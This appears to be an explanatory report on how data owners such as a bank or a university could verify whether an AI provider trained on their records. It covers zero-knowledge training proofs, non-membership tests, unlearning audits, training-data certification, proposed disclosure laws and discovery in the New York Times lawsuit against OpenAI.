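The bank first turns each record, with its 23 facts and the outcome, into a 48-byte commitment. It stores the commitments in a zero-knowledge set, a structure that Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian invented in 2003, and publishes only a short summary of the set. The bank can later prove whether any commitment is in the set without revealing the rest. Once it has published the summary, it cannot give a false answer.

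The provider uses the same public formula to commit to its own records. If both sides hold the same record, they get the same 48 bytes without communicating. The provider publishes these values, so the bank can look up each one in its own set and send the auditor a proof of the answer.

The provider also has to prove how it trained the model. In each training step, it adjusts the weight for each fact according to a sum over the training set:

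gradient for a fact = sum of (selected × error × value of the fact)

"Selected" is 1 for records in the current batch and 0 for all others, and the error is the prediction minus the true outcome. The provider proves that each sum is correct for the columns it committed to, without revealing which records it selected. Each sum covers the whole training set, so the proof takes as long for a small batch as for a large one.

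The bank has to publish its summary before the provider publishes its commitments. Otherwise, the bank could copy the provider's 48-byte values into its own set and "prove" that every record in the training set belonged to it, without knowing what any of them contained.

A match also shows only that both sides had the same record. Sharma treats any overlap as unauthorised use, but all 30,000 records should match if the fintech company ran the protocol for the model its licence covers.

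### What the protocol costs

The largest training set on which Sharma measured the protocol's resource use had 256 records with 23 facts each. (The abstract mistakenly calls 256 the batch size.) The table shows these measurements and what they would imply for 30,000 training records, a size at which nobody has run the protocol. In the last column, Sharma extrapolated the training-proof times, and the other figures are simple arithmetic.

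| | Measured | Extrapolated to 30,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one training step | About 3 seconds | About 6 minutes |
| Checking that proof | About 0.5 seconds | About 1 second |
| Size of that proof | About 80 kilobytes | About 150 kilobytes |
| Size of the membership proofs | About 20 kilobytes per record | About 600 megabytes in total |
| Checking the membership proofs | About 4.5 milliseconds per record | About 2 minutes in total |

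At this rate, the provider would need about 10 hours to prove 100 training steps. Sharma considers this acceptable for a one-off audit, which seems reasonable. He estimates the proof's size at 16 kilobytes for one step and 16 megabytes for 100, which contradict each other. The second estimate fits his measurements much better.

The thesis also gives inconsistent times for the membership check, ranging from 3.7 to 7.9 milliseconds. Checking a proof that a record is not in the bank's set takes longer, about 11.5 milliseconds. The number of these proofs depends on the size of the provider's training set, not the bank's. If the second company trained on 100,000 customers, the bank would have to produce 100,000 proofs, totaling about 2 gigabytes.

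A secure version would probably be slower, because the prototype does some of its arithmetic with 61-bit numbers, but the security proof assumes numbers of about 255 bits. The commitments also depend on a secret number that everyone must forget after the setup, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. The prototype generates it from a fixed text in the code. A real deployment would need several parties to generate it together so that none of them ever knows it.

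Sharma also ran complete audits in which the bank and the provider each had 4,096 records, and between 5 and 100 percent of the provider's records came from the bank. The auditor identified all the records that came from the bank and flagged none of the others. Sharma acknowledges that this was expected because nobody in the test tried to cheat. Sharma also says elsewhere in the thesis that the setup could handle at most 256 training records, so it is unclear what the training proofs in this test covered.

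### Two commitments that may not agree

The protocol has a serious gap, which Sharma acknowledges. The provider commits to its training set twice, once by column and once by record, but nothing proves that the two sets of commitments describe the same data. The proof of training uses only the column commitments, and the matching uses only the record commitments.

A cheating provider could therefore train on the bank's customers and commit to their data by column, then publish record commitments for 30,000 invented people. The proof of training would be valid. The bank would look up the invented people, find none of them in its set, and have to supply the proofs that clear the provider.

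Sharma calls the missing link the Consistent DataCommitment assumption and lists a proof of it as the most important future work. He suggests making the provider show that both sets of commitments agree at a randomly chosen point. Until someone builds this, the absence of a match would prove very little, but a match would still be strong evidence, because a provider has little reason to list the bank's records if it did not train on them.

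Even if this gap were closed, the Delft protocol would miss altered records because it finds only exact matches. Honest parties could also miss each other's records, because Sharma rescales every fact so that the lowest value in the dataset becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. If credit limits at the bank run from 10,000 to 1,000,000, a limit of 200,000 becomes −0.62. If the provider's limits run from 10,000 to 800,000, the same customer's limit becomes −0.52, and the two records no longer match. To avoid this, both sides would have to agree on the ranges beforehand.

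### Can someone test guessed records?

The provider's record commitments have the same weakness as plain hashes. The formula is public and uses no secret random number, so anyone can compute the commitment for a guessed record and look for it among the published values. Sharma confirms this when discussing the protocol's limits, and considers guessing infeasible when the facts vary widely but a real concern when they have few possible values.

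Most customers' records would be hard for a stranger to guess, because they contain six bills and six payments. The record of a customer who never used the card is much easier to guess, because all twelve amounts are zero. With 80 credit limits, 60 ages, two sexes, four education levels, three marital statuses and two outcomes, there are only 230,400 possible records, which a computer could probably try within hours. Someone who already knows a customer's bills and payments, such as another lender, could find out whether that customer is in the training set and whether they defaulted.

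Sharma proposes to fix this by adding a secret random number to each commitment. But matching only works if both sides compute the same value for the same record, and the thesis explains that different random numbers would prevent this. If both sides used the same secret number, outsiders could no longer test guesses, but the bank and the provider still could. Private set intersection avoids the problem because every comparison needs a secret from each side, but this means both must take part.

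The bank's own summary does not have this weakness, because the zero-knowledge set adds secret random numbers inside its structure. But if the provider did train on the bank's records, its published commitments would expose the customers in those records to guessing.

### Which models could use it?

The protocol works only for linear and logistic regression. Even for logistic regression, the provider would have to change how it trains. An ordinary model adds up the weighted facts to get a score x and turns it into a probability with a curve called the sigmoid. The proof system cannot handle that curve, so Sharma replaces it with a polynomial:

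1/2 + x/4 − x³/48

The error stays below 0.03 only for scores from about −1.8 to 1.8, not from −5 to 5 as he says. At a score of 5, the sigmoid gives a probability of 99.3 percent and the polynomial gives −85 percent. A provider that trained in the usual way could not produce a valid proof for its existing model, and one that trained with the polynomial would have to keep the scores small.

The protocol also treats the model's weights as public, because the auditor needs them to check each step. That might be acceptable if a regulator has ordered a company to publish the model, but a company that sells predictions from the cloud would be giving its product away. ZkAudit hides the weights behind a cryptographic commitment.

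The gradients are public too, and they can reveal training data. Suppose a batch contains only one record, the error is 0.2 and the customer's rescaled age is 0.5. The gradient for age is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The proof also includes the error, which is the gradient for the model's constant term, so anyone can divide 0.1 by 0.2 and recover the rescaled age. The same division works for the other 22 facts. This is harder with larger batches because they mix many customers' records, but Sharma's privacy proof takes the published weight updates as given and does not measure how much they reveal.

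## Can a provider prove that certain data was left out?

One match between the bank's records and a provider's training set is strong evidence that the provider used them. Proving that the records were left out is harder, because an innocent provider has to show that none of the 30,000 records influenced its model at any point, even through an earlier model or an altered copy. A search that finds no match doesn't rule out uses that the search couldn't detect.

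Proving that data was left out is difficult even when anyone can download the training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) needed documents that the open language model OLMo 2 was not trained on. It searched all 13 parts of the model's published training data, 8.3 tebibytes in total, for passages of at least 40 words shared with its candidate documents. It removed 156 overlapping candidates but could not rule out shorter or heavily paraphrased copies. The second credit company keeps its data secret, so the bank cannot run even this search.

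### A statistical test for absence

Dataset inference starts by assuming that the provider did not use the data, so a weak signal leaves the question open. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, reverse that assumption. Their test, PRISM, assumes that a language model did train on a dataset, and rejects this only if the evidence against it is strong:

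1. The auditor chooses a reference model that cannot have trained on the dataset, for example because it is older.
2. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the reference model on the dataset, while also training it to imitate the suspect model's probabilities. The copy approximates how the suspect model would behave if it had trained on the dataset.
3. Each of the three models ranks the documents by difficulty, based on the words it finds least likely.
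4. The auditor checks which ranking the suspect model's ranking resembles more:

difference = correlation with the reference model − correlation with the fine-tuned copy

A difference clearly above zero suggests that the suspect model did not train on the dataset. In the main experiment, PRISM correctly cleared four models on all eight datasets and never cleared a fifth model that had trained on all of them. But with either of two smaller reference models, PRISM wrongly cleared the fifth model on three of the four datasets tested. A provider that chose the reference model could therefore pick one that clears its model.

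The test also assumes that the provider used either the whole dataset or none of it, so it cannot rule out that the provider used 1,000 of 30,000 records. It requires running the owner's texts through the suspect model to get the probabilities of the words in each document.

### What a proof of exclusion has to cover

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a public trust that would license training data to AI developers. The trust would check that a developer used its data, that the developer used no other data, and that the model on sale is the one the trust checked. A proof that the bank's records had no influence would have to cover at least five things:

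| What the proof must cover | How the bank's records could get past a proof without it |
|---|---|
| The full training set | The provider commits to 70,000 customers but trains on 100,000. |
| Every earlier model it started from | The provider starts from the weights of the fintech company's licensed model and adds only its own customers. |
| Synthetic data | A model that has seen the records generates artificial customers, and the provider trains on those. |
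| Near-copies | The provider rounds every bill to the nearest ten, so no record matches exactly. |
| The model customers use | The provider has one model audited and sells another. |

Chan and colleagues would use a statistical test to check that the starting weights are random. If they are not, the provider needs a similar proof for the model they came from, and for any model that one started from. The provider also needs a proof for every model that wrote synthetic training data. To rule out near-copies, the two sides first have to agree on how different a record must be before it no longer counts as the bank's.

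### Proving that a record is not in a set

Zero-knowledge sets, which the Delft protocol uses for the bank's records, solve part of this problem. A provider could use one to prove that a record is not on its own committed list, without revealing even the list's length.

*zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) uses such sets for lists of software components. Suppose researchers discover a dangerous flaw in a common component, and a hospital wants to know whether its clinical software contains that component. The vendor does not want to reveal the whole list, and the hospital has no reason to trust the vendor's answer without proof. If the vendor committed to the list when it released the software, it can prove the answer. In tests on more than 43,000 real lists, every operation took less than a second.

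*Proofs of Zero Knowledge* explains that the proof of absence uses a tree. In a simplified version, the provider hashes each record to three binary digits, which determine the record's path through the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. A record with the hash 101 can only be stored at the end of the path right, left, right. The provider combines commitments to all eight places into a single published value. To prove that a record with the hash 110 is absent, the provider opens the commitments along the path right, right, left and shows that the place at the end is empty.

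Real trees have too many places to build in full, so the provider leaves out the large empty regions. When someone asks about a record that would fall in one of these regions, the provider generates a branch that leads to an empty place. The verifier cannot tell that the whole region is empty.

Sorger and colleagues also record the commitment in a public log, so a vendor cannot show one list to a regulator and another to its customers.

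The bank would still have to tell the provider which records it is asking about. Sending hashes instead would not protect records that are easy to guess. The Delft protocol avoids revealing the records by having the bank hold the set. Both versions find only exact matches. A proof of absence also covers only the list the provider committed to, and the provider could have trained on records it left off that list.

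### Is the committed dataset complete?

To show that nothing is missing from the list, the provider has to account for every training step. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a certificate that a provider builds during training. (This is Pratyusha Sharma, not the Sharma who wrote the Delft protocol.) At each step, the software records a hash of the data and a short summary of the weights before and after. It then repeats a random 1 percent of the steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. For a model with two billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

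Unlike Choi and colleagues' spot checks, this method reliably detected undeclared additions in the experiments, provided that they were large enough. Suppose the second company used the bank's 30,000 records in 300 undeclared steps. The chance that the software repeats at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If a company fitted the university's 1,000 discharge notes into ten training steps, the chance of catching it would be only about 10 percent. Repeating more steps would raise that chance but also slow the training.

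The certificate also depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the provider's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the provider cannot forge or modify this program, which is a strong assumption when the provider is under suspicion. The verifier needs at least the final weights, and the full range of checks also requires the training data. The bank would therefore need an arbiter to do the checking.

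A provider could also support a claim that data was left out by accounting for all of its computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed device that would sit next to an AI chip and record how much computation the chip performs. If the declared training runs account for everything the chips did, there was no time for a secret one. This could work for a large language model that takes weeks to train on thousands of chips, but not for the bank, because a small credit model can train in minutes on a laptop.

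### Commitments have to come first

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) found that the records of a training run do not always identify a single dataset. However, Dixit (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, concludes that false records are fundamentally limited and that auditors can in principle detect them. The order of disclosure also matters. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that certification schemes are unsafe if the provider sees the test data before it commits to its model.

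A sound audit therefore starts with commitments. For the bank's next licence, the order could be:

1. The bank commits to its records.
2. Before training, the provider commits to its dataset, its starting weights and its training code.
3. After training, the provider commits to the final weights.
4. Only then does the auditor choose the test data and reveal as much of it as the test requires.

The auditor needs fresh test data for the next model, because the provider may have learned something about the old data during the first audit. Liang and colleagues' proofs of a model's loss likewise require the provider to fix the model before learning which texts the auditor will use.

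### Is the audited model the one customers use?

To prove that certain data was left out, a provider needs both a proof of training and a proof of inference, like those FlashProve produces. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats these as separate classes. Luck and colleagues describe how an insurance company could use proofs of inference to show each customer that its certified model decided their claim.

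Chan and colleagues suggest a less demanding check for providers that rent computers from another company. The auditor gives that company a hash of the approved weights, and the company refuses to run a model with a different hash. This works only if the company is honest. If the provider uses its own machines and nobody else has the weights, Chan and colleagues see little that an auditor can do.

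Auditors can also compare the answers of two services. Researchers have developed such tests mainly to check whether companies that resell access to language models have secretly substituted a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests.

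A dishonest service may also substitute another model for only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. In simulations, the KBF test caught 95 percent of services that did this for 15 percent of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest companies run the same model in slightly different ways, so different answers do not always mean a different model.

Most of these tests look for models that differ noticeably in quality or price. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), differences within one family of models can be subtle and easy to hide. It would probably be even harder to tell apart two versions of a language model that differ only in whether they trained on 1,000 discharge notes. The bank has an advantage because a credit model should return exactly the same probability every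 time it receives the same customer's data.

### What happens when a licence ends?

Even a provider that had permission to use the data may later have to prove that the data is absent from its model. Suppose the fintech company's licence expires and it has to delete the 30,000 records. If it built its credit model from those records alone, it would have no data left for retraining. The contract should therefore state whether the company may keep the model, because a regulator might otherwise order the company to delete it. If the company also used other data, it could try to remove only the influence of the bank's records, a process called machine unlearning.

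Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, developed an early way to test such removal from outside. They designed it for medical models that customers can reach only through an interface. Suppose a hospital has withdrawn 800 X-rays:

1. The auditor trains a calibration model on similar X-rays with the same training algorithm, and holds some X-rays back.
2. The auditor uses three measures: whether the model's answer is right, how much probability it gives to the right answer, and how strongly it favours one answer over the others. For each measure, the auditor finds the threshold that best separates the calibration model's training images from those held back.
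3. The auditor runs the withdrawn X-rays through the suspect model and marks an image as remembered if it passes at least one threshold.
4. A t-test compares these marks with those of a perfectly remembered dataset, in which every image has a mark. If the p-value is 0.1 or less, the auditor concludes that the model does not remember the dataset.

The researchers trained a pneumonia classifier on 4,000 chest X-rays, divided into five groups of 800. EMA gave a p-value of 1.00 for each of these groups, and 0.00 for both 800 unused X-rays from the same collection and 800 X-rays of children from a different collection. These results did not change when the researchers added noise to 40 percent of the calibration images. The method that EMA was meant to replace wrongly reported all five training groups as removed.

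But EMA reports data as removed too easily. By the usual t-test formula, the p-value falls to about 0.08 if only three of the 800 images have no mark. EMA would therefore report that a model had forgotten the dataset even if it remembered the other 797 images. EMA worked in the experiments because the classifier remembered almost every training image. A credit model makes wrong predictions for many of the customers it was trained on, so EMA would probably report their records as removed even if the company had deleted nothing.

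### What newer checks found

Later researchers found other ways such tests can mislead. *SMI* (2026) warns that a failed membership test can falsely suggest that a model has forgotten data. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, point out that many checks stop working once the provider fine-tunes the model again or removes some of its weights. In their experiments, some unlearning methods based on fine-tuning appeared to strengthen the influence of the data they were supposed to remove.

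Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, first checked whether their membership test was reliable. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 texts, then fine-tuned the original models again without 200 of those texts. Since the new models had not been fine-tuned on those 200, a sound test should have given an AUC of about 0.5. On a collection of books, it gave 0.26 for one model and 0.12 for the other. When they compared the deleted books with unused ones from the same source, the first model's AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.52, which showed that the earlier result had mostly reflected differences between the books.

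Gulati and Wunder tried three faster methods that adjust the existing model instead of retraining it, using a collection of scientific abstracts on which the membership test was sound. In every setting, these methods either left traces of the deleted texts or damaged the rest of the model. In four of seven settings of one method, the average AUC was close to 0.5, which would normally count as success. But the model's perplexity on the texts it should have kept, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, was at least 12 times as high as before. The experiments covered only small models, so other methods or settings might do better.

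Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, measured how far several methods fall short of retraining. They used a parameter ε, which limits how much any result can differ in probability between the unlearned model and one trained without the data:

probability with unlearning ≤ e^ε × probability with retraining

The limit also applies in the other direction. If ε is 0, nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart. To estimate ε, the researchers trained models on randomly chosen batches of data, used each method to remove those batches, and tried to guess from the finished model which batches it had been trained on. Methods without a mathematical guarantee often had an ε of more than 50. At an ε of 50, a result could be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely with one kind of model as with the other, so the limit is almost meaningless. For two methods with a guarantee,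 the audit found only very small values, which is consistent with the guarantee but does not prove it.

These audits require repeated training runs, so a customer cannot run them through an interface. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) makes the related criticism that standard evaluations give the person who requested deletion no verifiable evidence that it happened. None of the 11 existing methods it compared combined such evidence with good forgetting, good performance on the remaining data and resistance to membership inference.

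### Retraining without the data

The clearest standard is still to retrain the model without the records. The new model cannot have learned from them as long as the company starts from weights that predate the records and leaves out any synthetic data derived from them. Retraining a large language model from scratch can be too expensive for a single deletion request, but retraining a small credit model costs very little, so the bank should require it.

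Retrained models also show what successful deletion looks like. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) describes an audit for financial models that trains several models with the deleted period and several without it, because two training runs can differ by chance. It then compares their average loss on that period:

separation = (average loss without the data − average loss with the data) / standard deviation

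If the averages were 0.53 and 0.50 and the standard deviation was 0.01, the separation would be 3, so the data would have left a clear trace. If the separation is close to zero, the test cannot distinguish a model that used the data from one that did not, so a pass would be little evidence that the data was left out.

The bank also needs evidence that the company retrained the model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can establish this by inspecting the model alone. In its protocol, the company proves that it updated the model by an agreed procedure and that the deleted record is not in the new dataset. The company has to repeat these proofs for every later update, because otherwise it could put the record back.

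The researchers built the protocol for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, so it could suit a credit model. Each record has its own identifier, but the protocol does not stop a dishonest company from adding the same customer again under a new one. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this case aside because a second, honest user might have submitted the same data.

### The Fairly Trained certificate

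Some providers offer a certificate instead of a technical proof. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, certifies generative AI models whose developers had permission to use all their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires the data to be supplied under a contract with a rights holder, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The developer must also check the rights to its data carefully and keep records of what it trained each model on.

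On paper, the requirements also cover any outside models the developer uses and the models that generate its synthetic data, two routes that a proof of training can miss. But the evidence is a written submission from the company. Fairly Trained reviews it, may ask for more information, and re-evaluates the certificate every year. The published process does not mention inspecting training files, testing the model or comparing it with the one that customers use. The fees would not pay for much technical investigation. A company with less than $100,000 in annual revenue pays $150 to apply and $500 a year, and one with more than $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year.

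A certificate may also cover only part of a product. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives the example of an image generator built from three models, which may have been trained on different data. RightsTech's *'Fairly Trained' debuts tougher standards for ethical AI certification* (2024) reports that, since 2024, companies that get individual models certified have had to tell users which parts the certificate covers. Fairly Trained also accepts licences from organisations such as record labels and image libraries, without requiring consent from each musician or photographer.

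The certificate could help a publisher choose which developers to work with, and a false submission might give the publisher grounds for a complaint. It would not help the bank, because a credit-scoring model is not generative AI. It also would not settle a dispute over a particular dataset, because it is a general claim about permission, not a statement that particular records are absent.

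## What can laws and courts make a provider disclose?

Certification like Fairly Trained's is voluntary, but a provider has to obey laws and court orders. Legislators in California, Washington and Europe have proposed several ways to make AI developers disclose what they trained on. Most of these proposals are about copyright, so they suit a publisher whose journals are on sale better than a bank with confidential records.

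### AB 412: asking the developer to search

AB 412, a California bill that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would have let copyright owners put the question to the developer directly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), an analysis of the version of 11 June 2026, describes the procedure:

1. The owner uses a form on the developer's website to prove their identity and give the registration numbers of their works at the US Copyright Office.
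2. Within 30 days, the developer searches every training dataset and other record that is reasonably likely to contain relevant information. The search has to find substantially similar copies as well as exact ones.
3. The developer sends the owner a list of any of their works that it found.

To find similar copies, the developer would use approximate fingerprints or an equivalent where appropriate. Unlike an ordinary hash, an approximate fingerprint changes only slightly when the work is altered, so it can match a cropped photograph or a book excerpt to the original.

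The owner would not have to send a copy in a form suitable for training a model. Earlier drafts required owners to compute the fingerprints and send them in, according to CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *AB 412*. The June version left this work to the developer. But a registration number identifies only a title and an author, and the developer needs something to compare its files with. It cannot buy an unpublished manuscript as it could a published novel. The bill let developers ask for other reasonably necessary information, which might have included excerpts.

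The owner would also have had to trust the developer's search. The bill did not provide for an outside auditor, and an owner who received an empty list could not tell whether the developer had searched properly. Earlier drafts would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used. The committee's introduction still mentions such a duty, but the provisions it lists would require developers to keep only the requests they receive. A developer that deleted its training files might therefore have had little left to search.

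The bill exempted models trained on no registered works, but the owner often wants to find out whether a model is in this group. It also exempted models trained only on works that the developer had licensed for training generative AI. That exemption did not specify which model the licence had to cover, so a developer licensed to train one model might not have had to answer questions about a second.

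A developer that missed the deadline would have owed the owner $1,000 for each day of delay, or actual damages if greater. An answer 60 days late could have cost the developer $60,000 plus legal fees. A later version, dated 30 June, gave developers 30 days' notice to fix a violation before an owner could sue.

California's AB 412 passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). On 13 August 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) listed it as held in committee. The bill can no longer pass, because California's constitution does not let the legislature pass ordinary bills after 31 August of an even-numbered year, although CalMatters still labels it "in progress". Its supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

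The bill would not have helped the bank anyway, because it covered only generative models, and a credit-scoring model is not one. Copyright also does not protect facts, such as what a customer owed in March, though it may protect an original selection or arrangement of them. The university's discharge notes are more likely to qualify for copyright, but the bill covered only works registered or indexed with the Copyright Office, apart from some old sound recordings. Registering a work normally means depositing a copy that the public can inspect, and the university cannot do that with patient records.

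### The TRAIN Act: a subpoena without a lawsuit

The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, is a bill that would give copyright owners a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence. Its sponsors modelled it on an existing process for internet piracy that lets copyright owners find out who is behind an infringing account, according to *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Welch's office.

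The owner would swear that they believe in good faith that the developer trained a generative model on their work. If the form was properly completed, the clerk of any federal district court would have to issue the subpoena. No judge would weigh the evidence first, although a court could later punish an owner who acted in bad faith.

The developer would then have to hand over copies of the owner's works that it had used for training, or records that identify those works with certainty. The subpoena could not cover anyone else's works. The owner would have to keep the material confidential and use it only to protect their rights.

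If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. The presumption covers only copying, so the developer could still deny infringement by arguing that the copying was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. The presumption might not apply to a developer that searched badly but reported in good faith that it had found nothing.

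Unlike AB 412, the TRAIN Act does not require copyright registration. Copyright arises as soon as someone writes a text down, so a hospital could request a subpoena for its unpublished discharge notes. It might not have to show the developer any of them, because the subpoena could describe them instead, for example as all notes from a named hospital between 2019 and 2022. The hospital could then compare whatever it received with its own files. This would work only if the developer's copies still showed where they came from, which de-identified notes may not. A university that holds the notes but not the copyright would need authority from the copyright owner.

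As with AB 412, the bank could not use the TRAIN Act, because its records are mostly facts and the suspect model is not generative.

The TRAIN Act has sponsors from both parties. *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the bill had stalled in the Senate for nearly two years before it was first introduced in the House in January 2026, as H.R. 7209. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 26 November 2026. The House and Senate versions will both lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes the bill first.

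Giella also reports that the White House wants courts to decide whether training is fair use, and has asked Congress not to interfere. The TRAIN Act is compatible with that position because it would not decide the question, but it would give owners more evidence to take to court.

### Public summaries of training data

Two laws require developers to publish information about their training data. California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires generative AI developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information.

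An owner that licensed a large dataset might find its name there, but restricted records that came through a third party would probably appear only as part of a broader category. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that, even with AB 2013 in force, owners would have to sue to find out whether a model was trained on a particular work.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks for different amounts of detail about different sources:

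- For data scraped from the web, the provider lists the top 10 percent of internet domains, measured by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer.
- For datasets licensed from rights holders, it says whether it has such licences and what types of content they cover, without naming each licensor.
- For other private datasets, it gives a general description unless the dataset is already publicly known.

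A newspaper with a large website might find its domain on the list, though the list would not show which articles the provider used. The summary is least detailed about private data, so a hospital would learn almost nothing from it. No EU summary would cover the bank's suspect model, because it can only score credit and so is not a general-purpose model.

A summary can still help a court case. If a provider states that it used no private medical data and its model later reproduces a confidential discharge note, the note's owner can point to the contradiction.

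### Presuming that the provider used the data

In December 2025, French senators introduced a bill that would shift the burden of proof to AI providers. If evidence from a model's development, deployment or output made it likely that the provider had used a copyrighted work, courts would presume that it had, and the provider would have to show that it had not. The French Senate passed the bill in April 2026 and sent it to the National Assembly, which may since have passed it.

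In March 2026, the European Parliament called for a presumption against providers that do not meet their transparency duties. Its resolution is not binding, and the European Commission would have to propose a law before the presumption could apply across the EU.

A presumption would make weak evidence much more useful. A membership test with an uncertain false-positive rate might not prove that a provider used a book, but it might make use likely enough to trigger the French rule. The rule would burden innocent providers, because it is so hard to prove that a work was absent from training. A provider with complete records and early commitments to its datasets could rebut the presumption much more easily than one with neither, so the rule would encourage good record-keeping.

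These proposals also apply to copyright and related rights. They would not directly help the bank prove that somebody had misused confidential facts.

### A locked room in San Francisco

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial through a process called discovery. The copyright cases against OpenAI show how this works for training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other newspapers and many authors have brought similar cases. A federal court in Manhattan is handling them together.

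Much of the public account of the inspection comes from a motion that the newspapers and other publishers filed in July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026), so it is largely one side's version. In February 2024, the Times asked for documents about the use of its articles in training. OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs inspect the training data for the models behind ChatGPT, but the two sides then spent months negotiating how.

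At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The court ordered OpenAI to set this up.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), drawn up for the authors' cases, shows how strict such inspections can be. A protective order limits who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. This one set the following rules for source code and left training data to a separate agreement:

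- The code stays on computers with no network connection, in a place such as the offices of the company's lawyers.
- Inspectors give five business days' notice and may not bring phones, cameras, computers or storage devices into the room.
- They may take notes on a separate computer but may not copy a line of code into them.
- The company may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorised copying.
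- If the inspectors need special software, they have to send it seven days in advance, and the company may not unreasonably refuse to install it.
- Only the other side's outside lawyers and up to three approved outside experts may see the code.

In the news cases, a *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) from the same court regulates other sensitive evidence. Each publisher may name up to five in-house lawyers to see it, as long as they have no part in competitive or editorial decisions. A stricter category, for outside lawyers only, covers agreements with third parties. That could matter in the bank's case, because the most useful document might be a contract under which somebody supplied data to the second credit company, and the bank's outside lawyers could read it but its own staff could not.

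### What went wrong with the searches

The News Plaintiffs say they faced nearly a dozen disruptions in their first week in the sandbox. They allege that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress, and that its engineers later erased their programs and search results from one machine. They then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

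OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* disputes the claim that data was erased. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was wrongly storing its results. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the Times only had to rerun its searches. Even by that account, OpenAI's staff could alter the machine that held the plaintiffs' results.

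In the July 2026 motion, the plaintiffs make a more serious accusation. They allege that OpenAI began searching its training data for their works before the first of them sued, yet told the court that it could not do so efficiently. They say they learned this only in April 2026, when OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, testified for a second time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the public version of his testimony is largely redacted, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the accusation.

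Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found Monaco poorly prepared for his first testimony and ordered him to answer questions for another three and a half hours, according to a news report quoted by the blogger Currier. She postponed a decision on sanctions.

The plaintiffs now want OpenAI to pay their legal and expert costs, including those of the inspections. Most of the other sanctions they seek concern ChatGPT's conversation logs. The logs record what the model gave its users, including any copied articles, but they are not direct evidence of what it was trained on.

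OpenAI opposed the motion in August. *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI regards the disputed conduct as routine in a heavily contested case. OpenAI's page about the lawsuit lists events up to 30 October 2026 and mentions no ruling on the motion, but OpenAI chooses what to include.

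The main case was also undecided in early November. The publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting to hear whether the judge would decide it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Who gets to run the search?

The dispute over the conversation logs tested whether a court would accept a search by the provider. In a November 2025 letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) offered to find potentially relevant conversations by matching short sequences of words, among other methods. The plaintiffs wanted a full sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

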